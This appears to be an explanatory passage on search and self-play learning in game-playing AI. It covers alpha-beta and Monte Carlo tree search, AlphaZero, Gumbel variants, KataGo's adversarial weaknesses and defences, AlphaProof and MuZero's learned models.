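This matters to anyone who wants to change a finished program's objective. Suppose the program needs a win to take first place in a tournament, so a draw is as bad as a loss. The builder changes the score for a draw from 0 to −1 in the rules code but doesn't retrain the network. In the middle of the game, hardly any simulations reach a draw, and the network's estimates still count a draw as 0. The program therefore plays much as before and starts to avoid draws only when the search reaches them, which may be too late.

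One remedy is to retrain the network. Another is to have it predict something the program can rescore, as SAI and KataGo do with points. In chess, a network could give separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Suppose it predicts 30%, 60% and 10% for a quiet line, and 45%, 10% and 45% for a sharp one. With draws scored as 0, the quiet line is worth 0.2 and the sharp one 0. With draws scored as −1, they are worth −0.4 and −0.1, so the program picks the sharp line. The program couldn't make this switch if the network output only the values 0.2 and 0. The rescored values still aren't quite right, because the network learned its probabilities from games in which both sides scored a draw as 0.

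### Alpha-beta search

Alpha-beta search can use the same rules and objective as MCTS, but combines evaluations differently. At each position it takes the evaluation that is best for the player to move, as in Shannon's design. The root's value is therefore the evaluation of a single position at the edge of the tree.

Alpha-beta search is named after two bounds, alpha and beta, which let it skip moves without changing the result. Suppose the program knows that one move guarantees it a value of at least 0.3, and the first reply it examines to a second move gives it −0.1. The opponent can hold the second move to −0.1 or less, which is already worse than the first move, so the program can skip the other replies. If it always examines the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only 1,799 of the 810,000 positions four moves ahead, but it saves much less when the moves are badly ordered.

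Good move ordering is therefore worth a lot of effort. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero faced ran a shallow search first and used its results to order the moves for a deeper one. It also took shortcuts that could occasionally be wrong, such as assuming that passing would be worse than the best available move. Its evaluation was unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so it played out the captures before evaluating the position.

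Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network better than taking the extreme value. Suppose a player can choose between 20 positions that are all truly worth 0, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of the 20 estimates will usually be within about 0.02 of the truth. The highest will be about 0.19 too high on average, because searching for a maximum tends to find the positions that the evaluation overrates. Alpha-beta search passes this highest estimate up the tree.

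Averaging can also overrate a blunder. Suppose the opponent has 20 replies, of which 19 leave the program with a value of 0.5 and one makes it lose at once, for a value of −1. The plain average is 0.425, although the move loses against the best reply. MCTS avoids this mistake by sending most of its simulations to the reply that is best for the opponent. Once 95% of them go there, the move's value falls to −0.925. But if the network gives that reply a very low prior, the search may take a long time to find it.

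AlphaZero showed that MCTS could win at chess, where it had previously done much worse than alpha-beta search. AlphaZero searched only 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, but made up for this by judging each position with a large network and concentrating on far fewer lines of play. In the published version of the work, where the speeds were 60,000 and 60 million, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It also beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

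These matches compared whole programs, so we can't tell from them how much of the advantage came from averaging. Later developments make it doubtful that averaging was essential. In 2020, Stockfish added a small neural network, whose evaluations it uses in an alpha-beta search. The network is designed so that the program can update much of the network's calculation after a move instead of starting again, which keeps the search fast. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second.

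Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 Elo points stronger again. A 44-point lead means scoring about 56% in a match. Stockfish's developers report that it consistently wins engine championships. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, is its main rival using a different method and won a top engine championship in 2019. Stockfish combines alpha-beta search with a small, fast network. That network learned partly from a larger one, as a strong Leela network rescored the hundreds of billions of positions in its training data.

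### How search improves on the network

In reinforcement learning, a policy improvement is a change that raises a policy's expected value, or at least doesn't lower it. In the six-simulation example, sampling a move from the network's probabilities gives an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.14. Sampling in proportion to the visit counts gives 0.27, and always playing the most visited move gives 0.4. AlphaZero trains its network to match the visit counts, so the next search starts from better priors.

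The selection rule began as a heuristic, and for several years nobody had a precise account of what its visit counts were approximating. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, supplied one. They showed that the counts approximate the probabilities y that maximise

Σ y(a) V(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The sum is the expected value of choosing each move a with probability y(a). KL(P, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals Σ P(a) log(P(a) / y(a)). It is 0 when y matches the prior and grows as the two move apart, so the second term penalises the search for departing from the network's preferences. This kind of penalty is called regularisation, and some methods that train a policy without a planner use it too. The strength of the penalty is

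λ = c √n / (k + n)

where n is the number of simulations so far and k the number of legal moves. The best probabilities are y(a) = λP(a) / (α − V(a)), with α chosen to make them add up to 1.

After six simulations in the example, λ is 0.30, and the exact solution gives the knight, bishop and pawn moves 26%, 69% and 5%. The visit counts give them 33%, 67% and 0%. After 800 simulations with the same values, λ would be only 0.04 and the bishop move would get about 95%, because longer searches depend more on the values found and less on the prior.

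Grill and colleagues proved two results that explain why the visit counts follow this solution. First, if the counts are treated as continuous, the rule always picks the move whose next visit would raise the objective fastest. Second, when one extra visit is added to each move's count, the rule never picks a move whose share of visits already exceeds its share in the exact solution. If the solution stayed fixed during the search, no move's share would differ from it by more than (k − 1) / (k + n), where k is the number of legal moves and n is the number of simulations. With 30 legal moves and 800 simulations, this limit is 3.5 percentage points.

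This result means that a search with accurate values can still play a poor move if the prior strongly favours it and there are few simulations. When explaining a move, it is therefore useful to test whether the program changes it when given more time, which weakens the prior's influence. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* credits this work with justifying AlphaZero's rule in hindsight. The exploration bonus in UCT, the older rule for MCTS, grows with the square root of log n, whereas AlphaZero's grows with √n, which previously had no comparable justification.

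### Searching with very few simulations

The same bound shows why AlphaZero's method can fail when simulations are scarce. A full-size Go board allows up to 362 moves, counting a pass. With 16 simulations, the bound on the error is 96 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee. Most moves get no visits, and a good move found late can get only a few. Grill and colleagues therefore proposed using the exact solution instead of the visit counts, which worked better than the original method, especially with few simulations.

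A short search can do worse than no search. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true values are 0, 0 and 1. Choosing at random with those probabilities earns 0.2 on average. Under AlphaZero's rule, a search with two simulations tries the first two moves, finds both worth 0 and plays one of them, so it earns nothing. A longer search would not try the third move until the fourth simulation.

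During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root, so that it doesn't always try the same moves. This sometimes leads it to the third move, but it can also spoil priors that were already right. Danihelka and colleagues use randomness more carefully in their version, Gumbel AlphaZero:

1. For each move, draw a random number g from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and add it to the logarithm of the move's prior.
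2. Visit the moves with the highest totals, as many as the simulations allow.
3. Play the visited move with the highest g + log P + wV, where w is a positive weight.

Because g follows a Gumbel distribution, the move with the highest total in the first step is a random sample from the network's probabilities. The search always visits this move, and another move can replace it in the last step only if that other move's value is at least as high. If the values are correct, the final choice is therefore at least as good on average as a move sampled from the network. This argument requires the last step to reuse the same g.

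In the example, the two visited moves include the third move 49% of the time. In the Go experiments, w was 50 plus the number of visits to the most visited move, so w is 51 here. With w this large, a value of 1 outweighs almost any random number, and the method earns about 0.49 instead of 0.

When there are more simulations than candidate moves, Gumbel AlphaZero uses a knockout procedure called sequential halving. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it spends about 50 simulations on all 16, drops the worse half, spends another 50 on the remaining 8, and continues until one is left. AlphaZero's rule for choosing which move to simulate comes from work on slot machines, where a gambler wants every pull to pay well. At the root of a search, however, only the final choice matters, so visiting a bad move does no harm beyond the time it takes.

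Danihelka and colleagues tested the idea on a 9×9 Go board in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model. The ordinary version failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. On the full-size board, with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version did as well as the ordinary one or better. So the new method is most useful to builders who can't run long searches.

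More simulations still help, because a policy that is guaranteed not to get worse may still improve only a little. Wu and colleagues raised the number of simulations from 2 to 200 while training Gumbel programs. In 9×9 Go and Othello, this produced much stronger play than spreading the same total number of simulations evenly across training.

### Allowing for uncertain values

Gumbel AlphaZero never does worse than its network on average if the values are right, but many policy changes would meet that condition. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, October 2026) examines which change is best. It proves that if a program can change its policy only in a certain set of positions, the best change is the solution of a smaller planning problem, in which the program chooses freely inside the set and follows its old policy everywhere else.

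A search tree is roughly such a set. When a line of play leaves it, the search stops and uses a value estimate. If play can't return to the set after leaving it, and the estimate is the old policy's true value, solving this shortened problem also gives the best improvement. If play can return, the solution may not be the best, but it is still at least as good as looking one move ahead and then following the old policy.

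In practice the values are uncertain, and some are much more uncertain than others. Oren and colleagues derive a rule that allows for this. It makes a move's new probability proportional to

P · exp(A / η), where η = β (1 + σ² / τ²)

A is the move's estimated advantage, meaning its value minus the average value under the current policy. σ² is the variance of the error in that estimate, and τ² describes how much true advantages usually vary. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one.

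Suppose two moves have the same prior and an estimated advantage of 0.3, with β and τ² both set to 0.1. One move has had many visits, so its σ² is 0.002, and the other has had few, so its σ² is 0.1. The rule multiplies the first move's probability by 19 and the second's by 4.5, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Gumbel AlphaZero would treat the two moves alike, because it uses one weight for every move, based on the position's most visited move.

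After the same amount of training, a 9×9 Go program using the new rule was 108 Elo points stronger than Gumbel AlphaZero, averaged over five runs, which corresponds to scoring about 65% against it. The lead grew to 277 points, or about 83%, when the network also predicted a separate value for each move. Adding these predictions to Gumbel AlphaZero made it weaker, perhaps because it had no way to give less weight to the unreliable ones. In a separate test that kept the network fixed, the new rule with these predictions was the strongest option at every search length tried, in both 9×9 Go and chess.

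The claim of optimality in the title depends on several assumptions. Oren and colleagues assume that the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and they simplify the resulting problem to make it solvable. They say that other assumptions would lead to other rules. In the board-game experiments, they also assume that a move's variance is inversely proportional to its number of visits. This is reasonable when the network's errors differ from one position to the next, because they then tend to cancel. If the network overrates every position with a certain kind of attack, more visits will lower the estimated variance of a value that is still wrong.

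## Training the evaluation by self-play

AlphaZero's search depends on move probabilities and values from its network. These are random at the start of training, and AlphaZero improves them by playing against itself.

### The training loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself, with a search of 800 simulations before each move.
2. For every position, it records π, the proportion of the search's visits that went to each move. Once the game is over, it adds the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1 from the viewpoint of the player to move.
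3. A training process takes random batches of recent positions and adjusts the network so that its move probabilities p get closer to π and its value v gets closer to z.
4. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

In practice the steps run at the same time. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a chess run that kept the latest million positions and gave the game-playing machines a fresh copy of the network every 1,000 training steps. It used no more than about 30 positions per game, because consecutive positions are so alike that the network might memorise particular games. To vary the openings, it chose the first 30 moves of each game (counting both sides) at random, weighted by their visits in the search.

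In step 4, AlphaGo Zero replaced its best earlier network with a new one only if the new one won 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test. KataGo uses a milder version, in which the new network must win at least half of 200 games.

### The loss

The adjustments in step 3 reduce a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. If the network gives a position 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the term is 0.64. If the player loses, it is 1.44. Training includes many similar positions with different results, and the value with the smallest average squared error is the average result. If players in such positions win 45% of the time, draw 30% and lose 25%, the best v is 0.2. This is the expected score, which AlphaZero aims to maximise. With absolute errors, the best v would be the median result, 0, and the search would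 no longer be maximising the expected score.

The second term compares the network's probability for each move with that move's share of the visits. It multiplies each share by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds up the results and flips the sign. In the earlier example with six simulations, the network gave the three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while their shares of the visits were 1/3, 2/3 and 0. The term is 0.84, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.64 if the probabilities matched the shares. The term is largest when the network gives almost no probability to a move that the search visited often.

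In the third term, θ stands for the network's weights, ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares, and c for a small constant. This term, which isn't specific to chess, keeps the weights small and so makes it harder for the network to fit chance details of particular games.

The game result z is the only one of the two training targets that comes directly from the rules. The move probabilities π come from the program's own search, so the network can't learn from them about a good move that the search keeps missing.

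### Why the loop improves play

Because the search usually improves on the network's own choices, training the network to match π gives the next search better priors. Play in the games improves too, so z increasingly reflects who wins when both sides play well.

At first, the only reliable information comes from the ends of games. Even with a random network, the search can find a checkmate one move away, because the rules score it exactly. The network learns to give high values to positions just before checkmate, so later searches only need to reach one of those positions to identify a good line. Over many rounds, this information spreads back towards the opening.

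Another advantage, according to Plaat, is that the opponent is always exactly as strong as the learner, so the problems start easy and get harder as the program improves. He attributes AlphaGo Zero's shorter training time to this. It trained in days, while AlphaGo, which began with human games, needed weeks or months.

Self-play does not guarantee steady progress. Some idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real network only approximates its targets and trains only on positions that its own games reach. A new version can beat the previous one and still lose to a quite different opponent, just as paper beats rock but loses to scissors.

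### The chess run and the matches with Stockfish

AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate training games and 64 newer ones to train the network. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at one second per move.

The fully trained program then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. It won 25 of the 28 as White. Its score was 64% of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo.

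Many chess programmers thought the conditions were unfair. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that the version was a year old and that its 1-gigabyte hash table, which stores positions it has already searched, was far too small for 64 processor threads. Each side also had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't benefit from its methods for saving time for difficult positions. Others complained that Stockfish had no opening book.

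The 1,000-game match in the 2018 *Science* paper addressed most of these complaints. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had a 32-gigabyte hash table. AlphaZero scored 57% of the points, a lead of about 50 Elo. The complaints were therefore reasonable, and the first match may have exaggerated the gap, although longer thinking times also produce more draws. AlphaZero also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. The hardware still couldn't be equalised, because Stockfish couldn't use AlphaZero's chips.

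### How KataGo made training cheaper

AlphaZero's method uses a great deal of computation. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication for Go, took about 74 GPU-years, or the work of one graphics processor for 74 years. Wu trained KataGo to surpass it with about 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth as much. He then repeated the first two days of training several times, each time leaving out one technique, and estimated how much this slowed learning.

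| Technique | Slowdown without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point on the board | 1.65 times |
| Giving each part of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and small optimisations | 1.55 times |
| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try more moves, then removing the wasted visits from π | 1.25 times |

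The first technique, predicting who will own each point, addresses a weakness of the target z. A game lasts hundreds of moves, but every position in it gets the same result as its target, including positions from before the decisive mistake. If a player loses because of a fight in one corner, the ownership errors are largest in that corner, whereas z doesn't indicate where the game was lost. KataGo uses its ownership predictions only to help the network learn, not to choose moves.

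Mixing long and short searches resolves a conflict between the two training targets. Learning the value takes many finished games, even if the play is slightly worse, while learning the move probabilities takes long searches that can find something new. At the start of training, KataGo ran 600 simulations on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the positions where it ran 600. This averages 225 simulations per move, so the same computation produces about 2.7 times as many games as running 600 on every move.

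The slowdowns in the table multiply to a factor of about nine, well short of fifty. Part of the rest probably comes from KataGo using small networks early in training and fewer simulations than ELF's 1,600 per move. Some of the techniques also helped more as training went on, so two-day tests may understate their benefit.

### What the network learns to value

AlphaZero's objective has no terms for pieces or king safety. To see whether its network learned about them anyway, McGrath and colleagues used code from Stockfish 8 and code of their own to measure human chess concepts in about 100,000 positions from human games. They then tried to predict each measurement from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network, and repeated this for every layer and at many points in training.

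Many concepts, including Stockfish's overall score for a position, became predictable, most of them from about 32,000 training steps onwards. By the middle layers of the trained network, the weighted sum explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's score.

The researchers also predicted the network's value from the concepts. Material started to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. When the researchers used only the numbers of pieces, the weights settled close to the values in chess books after 128,000 steps. It makes sense that a program that learns from results would learn about material first, because being a queen ahead is a simple sign that a player will probably win, whereas king safety depends on many details.

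The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, reached similar conclusions before seeing the measurements, by looking at samples of 100 games between versions from different stages of training. The version from 16,000 steps lost to the one from 32,000 because it misjudged exchanges of pieces. The 32,000-step version in turn underestimated the attacks of the 64,000-step version.

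These results are correlations, so a concept may be predictable from the network's activity even if the network doesn't use it, or uses something else that usually goes with it. In the 12 positions where the estimate of Stockfish's score was most wrong in White's favour, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore this because its search plays out captures before evaluating a position. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. What an evaluation needs to include therefore depends partly on the search that uses it.

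*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) found similar concepts in an AlphaZero program for the board game Hex, and used behavioural tests to connect them to the program's play. AlphaZero also seems to have learned concepts that people hadn't. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero's chess network, checked that another AI agent could learn them, and turned them into puzzles. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the puzzles and got better at solving positions of the same kind.

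Chance also affects which moves the network gives high probability. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of the networks gave about 90% probability to one reply for Black, and the other two gave nearly as much to a different one. Chess theorists consider both replies about equally good. AlphaZero's objective, rules and search alone do not explain why it chooses one over the other.

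### The same algorithm with different rules

If AlphaZero learns piece values from game results, changing how the pieces move should change their values. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained it from scratch on ordinary chess and nine variants, with the same settings each time. For each version, they took 10,000 fast self-play games and found the piece values that best predicted the winner. The table gives some of these values in pawns.

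| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can always advance two squares ("Torpedo") | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Pawns that move more freely are stronger, so every other piece is worth fewer pawns. In Torpedo chess, passed pawns (those with no enemy pawns in their way) became very hard to stop. Fewer games ended in draws. When pawns could move sideways, AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns, which would usually be a bad trade in ordinary chess. Kramnik found some of the patterns quite alien. Without castling, both kings tended to stay exposed, and both sides attacked.

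Eight of the nine variants change which moves are legal, so they change AlphaZero's model but not its objective. The stalemate variant keeps the same legal moves but changes the objective by scoring a forced stalemate as a win instead of a draw. Rooks became worth less relative to pawns, perhaps because an extra pawn now wins some endgames that used to be draws. Kramnik thought the change had little effect on the opening and middlegame.

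AlphaZero made some odd moves because its objective had no discount and no penalty for delay. In a variant where players can capture their own pieces, about 1% of these self-captures were of the player's own queen, mostly for no purpose in positions that were already won. A win without the queen counted as much as a win with it, so such a capture is not evidence of a bad evaluation if the position is still a certain win.

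### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Self-play gives no direct evidence about positions the program avoids. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such gaps in KataGo by training an adversary program to beat it. They used a loop like AlphaZero's with two changes. First, the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Second, its search used KataGo's network, rather than its own, to predict KataGo's replies.

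The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer Go rules in use. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the outcome, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played against this version.

A second adversary exploited a deeper problem by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounding the ring and capturing it. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo with the passing rule and no search. The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than the best human players. At that setting, the adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule and 1,007 of 1,052 against KataGo with it. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

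The adversary loses to human amateurs and beats KataGo only by exploiting a particular weakness. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from its games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

KataGo lost the ring of stones because of a fault in its evaluation. It typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often didn't show that it was losing until one move before the capture. The model and the objective weren't the cause, because the model has the exact rules of Go and the objective gives no credit for losing the stones.

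More search helped KataGo less than one might expect. It lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move, and 72% with ten million, a setting at which a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

One reason is that the search uses the same network to evaluate every position where it stops. Averaging these evaluations doesn't help, because the network makes the same mistake in every position with the ring. The search finds no evidence of danger until it gets close to the capture. It rarely explores those positions, because it also uses the network to predict the opponent's moves, and the adversary's moves look bad to a normal Go player.

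If a danger becomes visible only after five moves by the adversary, and the network gives each of those moves a prior of 5%, only about one visit in three million will reach it, even ignoring KataGo's own choices in between. This is because all the values look alike until the danger appears, so the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. A search with 4,096 visits will almost certainly miss the danger, and one with ten million will find it about three times, which may be too few to change the average.

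### Attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings of stones as starting points for a small fraction of its self-play games, at first 0.08%. Within months the original adversary could hardly win. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against one of the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

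Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. For the first defence, they spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the new KataGo. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each version.

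| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these adversaries won by capturing rings. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, but a human player would find the variations about equally easy to handle. Another adversary used a different method, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

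The defences did make attacks harder. After the arms race, an adversary trained from an early starting point won 81% of its games when KataGo had 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Defending against any one fixed adversary took fairly little compute. But KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning a rule that covered the rest.

The result for the vision transformer makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the main cause. A separate 2024 study also found that a network combining both designs was more robust than a convolutional one but still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An opponent with the same weakness never attacks a ring properly, so the network can keep misjudging whether stones are safe. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding ways to generate attacks with less computation,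 since the attacks in the arms race took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, applies a similar loop to mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes how it writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The state is what remains to be proved, and an action is the next step of the proof. Lean serves as the model because it computes what remains after each step. It also detects when the proof is complete and correct. Each step subtracts one point from the score, which favours short proofs. As in AlphaZero, a network guides a tree search by suggesting steps and estimating values, then learns from the search results.

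AlphaProof differs from AlphaZero mainly because a proof has no opponent. In chess, self-play supplies endless new positions at the right level of difficulty, but AlphaProof needs problems from elsewhere. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean in many versions, producing about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each one. Its network also doesn't start this training from random weights, because it has already learned from code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs.

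If AlphaProof's network misjudges a state, the search may take longer or fail, but Lean won't accept a false proof. The translation into Lean is a weaker point, since a correct proof is of little use if the formal statement doesn't mean the same as the original problem. People therefore translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition.

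For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also continues training after it sees the question. It generates many variations on the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them, which took days for some of the Olympiad problems. The network can therefore learn the mathematics relevant to that problem. KataGo's network stays fixed during a game, so when a ring of stones appears on the board, KataGo can only respond by searching longer.

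## Learning a model where no rules are given

AlphaZero, KataGo and AlphaProof plan with exact rules that people wrote down. Nobody can write such rules for a robot arm in a cluttered kitchen, and an agent that sees only a video game's screen isn't given them. These agents have to learn a model from experience, usually a neural network that predicts what follows an action.

The builder first has to decide what the network should predict. The most direct choice is the next observation, such as the next frame of video. Predicting whole frames keeps everything that might matter, but the network must also model irrelevant details such as drifting clouds and flickering lights. Compressing each frame into a few hundred numbers and predicting only those takes less computation. The narrowest option is to predict only rewards, values and likely actions, since a planner like AlphaZero's needs nothing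 else.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the ability to change an agent's goal while keeping its model as a main advantage of world models. This works if the model describes the environment. A model that predicts only the score of one task is less flexible, because it may have discarded information that a new goal depends on.

### MuZero

MuZero predicts only what its search needs. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions, all of them neural networks:

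- The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts a reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs action probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

Here k is the number of imagined steps from the present. The hidden state has no fixed meaning, and training does not require it to hold enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen.

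MuZero uses AlphaZero's MCTS but computes the next hidden state with g instead of the game's rules. It checks for legal moves only in the position actually on the board. Deeper in the tree, the search could include illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give them almost no probability because they never occur in its training games. When the search reaches the end of a game, such as checkmate, it uses the network's prediction instead of an exact score. It can even continue past that point, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

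Video games require another change because their scores have no fixed range. A value of 5,000 would make the exploration bonus in AlphaZero's selection rule negligible. MuZero therefore rescales each value using the lowest and highest values found so far in the search tree. If these are 200 and 260, a value of 245 becomes 0.75.

To train the three functions, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and computes s⁰ from the real observations. It then feeds in the actions that the agent actually took, without any further observations, and compares its predictions with what happened. The loss adds up the errors over K = 5 imagined steps:

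l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The three terms in the brackets measure the errors in the predicted reward, value and action probabilities against the real reward u, a value target z and the search's visit shares π, respectively. Since later predictions depend on repeated use of g, training favours hidden states that are still useful several steps on.

In board games, z is the final result, as in AlphaZero. An Atari game can last half an hour, so there MuZero adds up the next n rewards and then uses the search's own value estimate ν:

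zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

Suppose the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 10, and the search then estimates a value of 50. With MuZero's discount of 0.997, the target is 9.94 + 49.55 = 59.49. At this discount a reward loses half its weight after 231 decisions, or about 15 seconds of play.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although AlphaZero had the exact rules and a larger network. It also learned to play 57 Atari games, with a median score of 2,041% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The best earlier agent, R2D2, which had no model, had a median score of 1,921%, and MuZero outscored it in 42 of the games. MuZero also outscored SimPLe, an agent that predicts whole frames, in every game, although SimPLe had learned from far less play.

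A learned model also helps an agent learn more from past games. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze reruns the search on stored positions with the latest network and trains on the new results. With 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of the usual amount, it reached a median score of 731%, compared with 431% for the best agent without a model on the same number of frames.

### Value equivalence

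A model can be wrong about what happens and still lead to the right choice. Suppose a model predicts that option B always gives a reward of 1.5, when B really gives 3 half the time and nothing otherwise. The prediction is wrong in every episode but equals B's average reward, so an agent that maximises expected reward still picks B over an option A with a lower expected reward.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Given a policy π and any function v that assigns values to states, a model produces an updated value for each state:

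Tπv(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γv(s′) ]

The policy supplies the action a, and the model supplies the reward and the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

The sets of policies and functions determine how much the model may leave out. For example, if an agent already has the right rewards for an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a complete table of transition probabilities has 360 free numbers. If the model must give the right updates for four sufficiently different policies and five independent functions, at most 200 of the 360 numbers remain free. With ten independent functions, none remain free, and only the true model qualifies. A value-equivalent model is therefore simpler only if the agent can restrict the policies or functions it will consider.

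Grimm and colleagues also proved that the usual way of fitting a model, which makes the observed transitions as likely as possible, can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one. For example, a small network might use its capacity on a busy background and blur the ball that decides the score. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) drops the set of functions and requires only that the model give each policy its true value. It shows that a simplified version of MuZero's loss puts an upper limit on the model's error by this standard.

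Whether a model is value-equivalent also depends on the objective. The cautious agent maximises its chance of ending with at least 1. If it planned with the model in which B always gives 1.5, it would rate A and B equally, even though A is certain to reach 1 and B reaches it only half the time.

### Where MuZero's model goes wrong

MuZero's loss is designed to produce value equivalence, but training may not achieve it. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 20 to 30 agents on each and compared the rewards the models predicted with the real ones.

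The model's predictions over short horizons were very accurate when the agent followed its own policy. The error grew with each further step, even though this policy had produced the training data. The researchers then checked every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be.

This limits what planning can add, because an improved policy has to do something the old one rarely did. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the same agent's later, better policies. Searching deeper in a model won't find a good policy that the model evaluates inaccurately.

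He and colleagues tested planning directly by running MCTS with random rollouts in place of the value network. When they also replaced the learned prior with equal probabilities for all actions, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior restored, searching the learned model improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than searching with the true rules did. In Breakout, it didn't improve on the policy.

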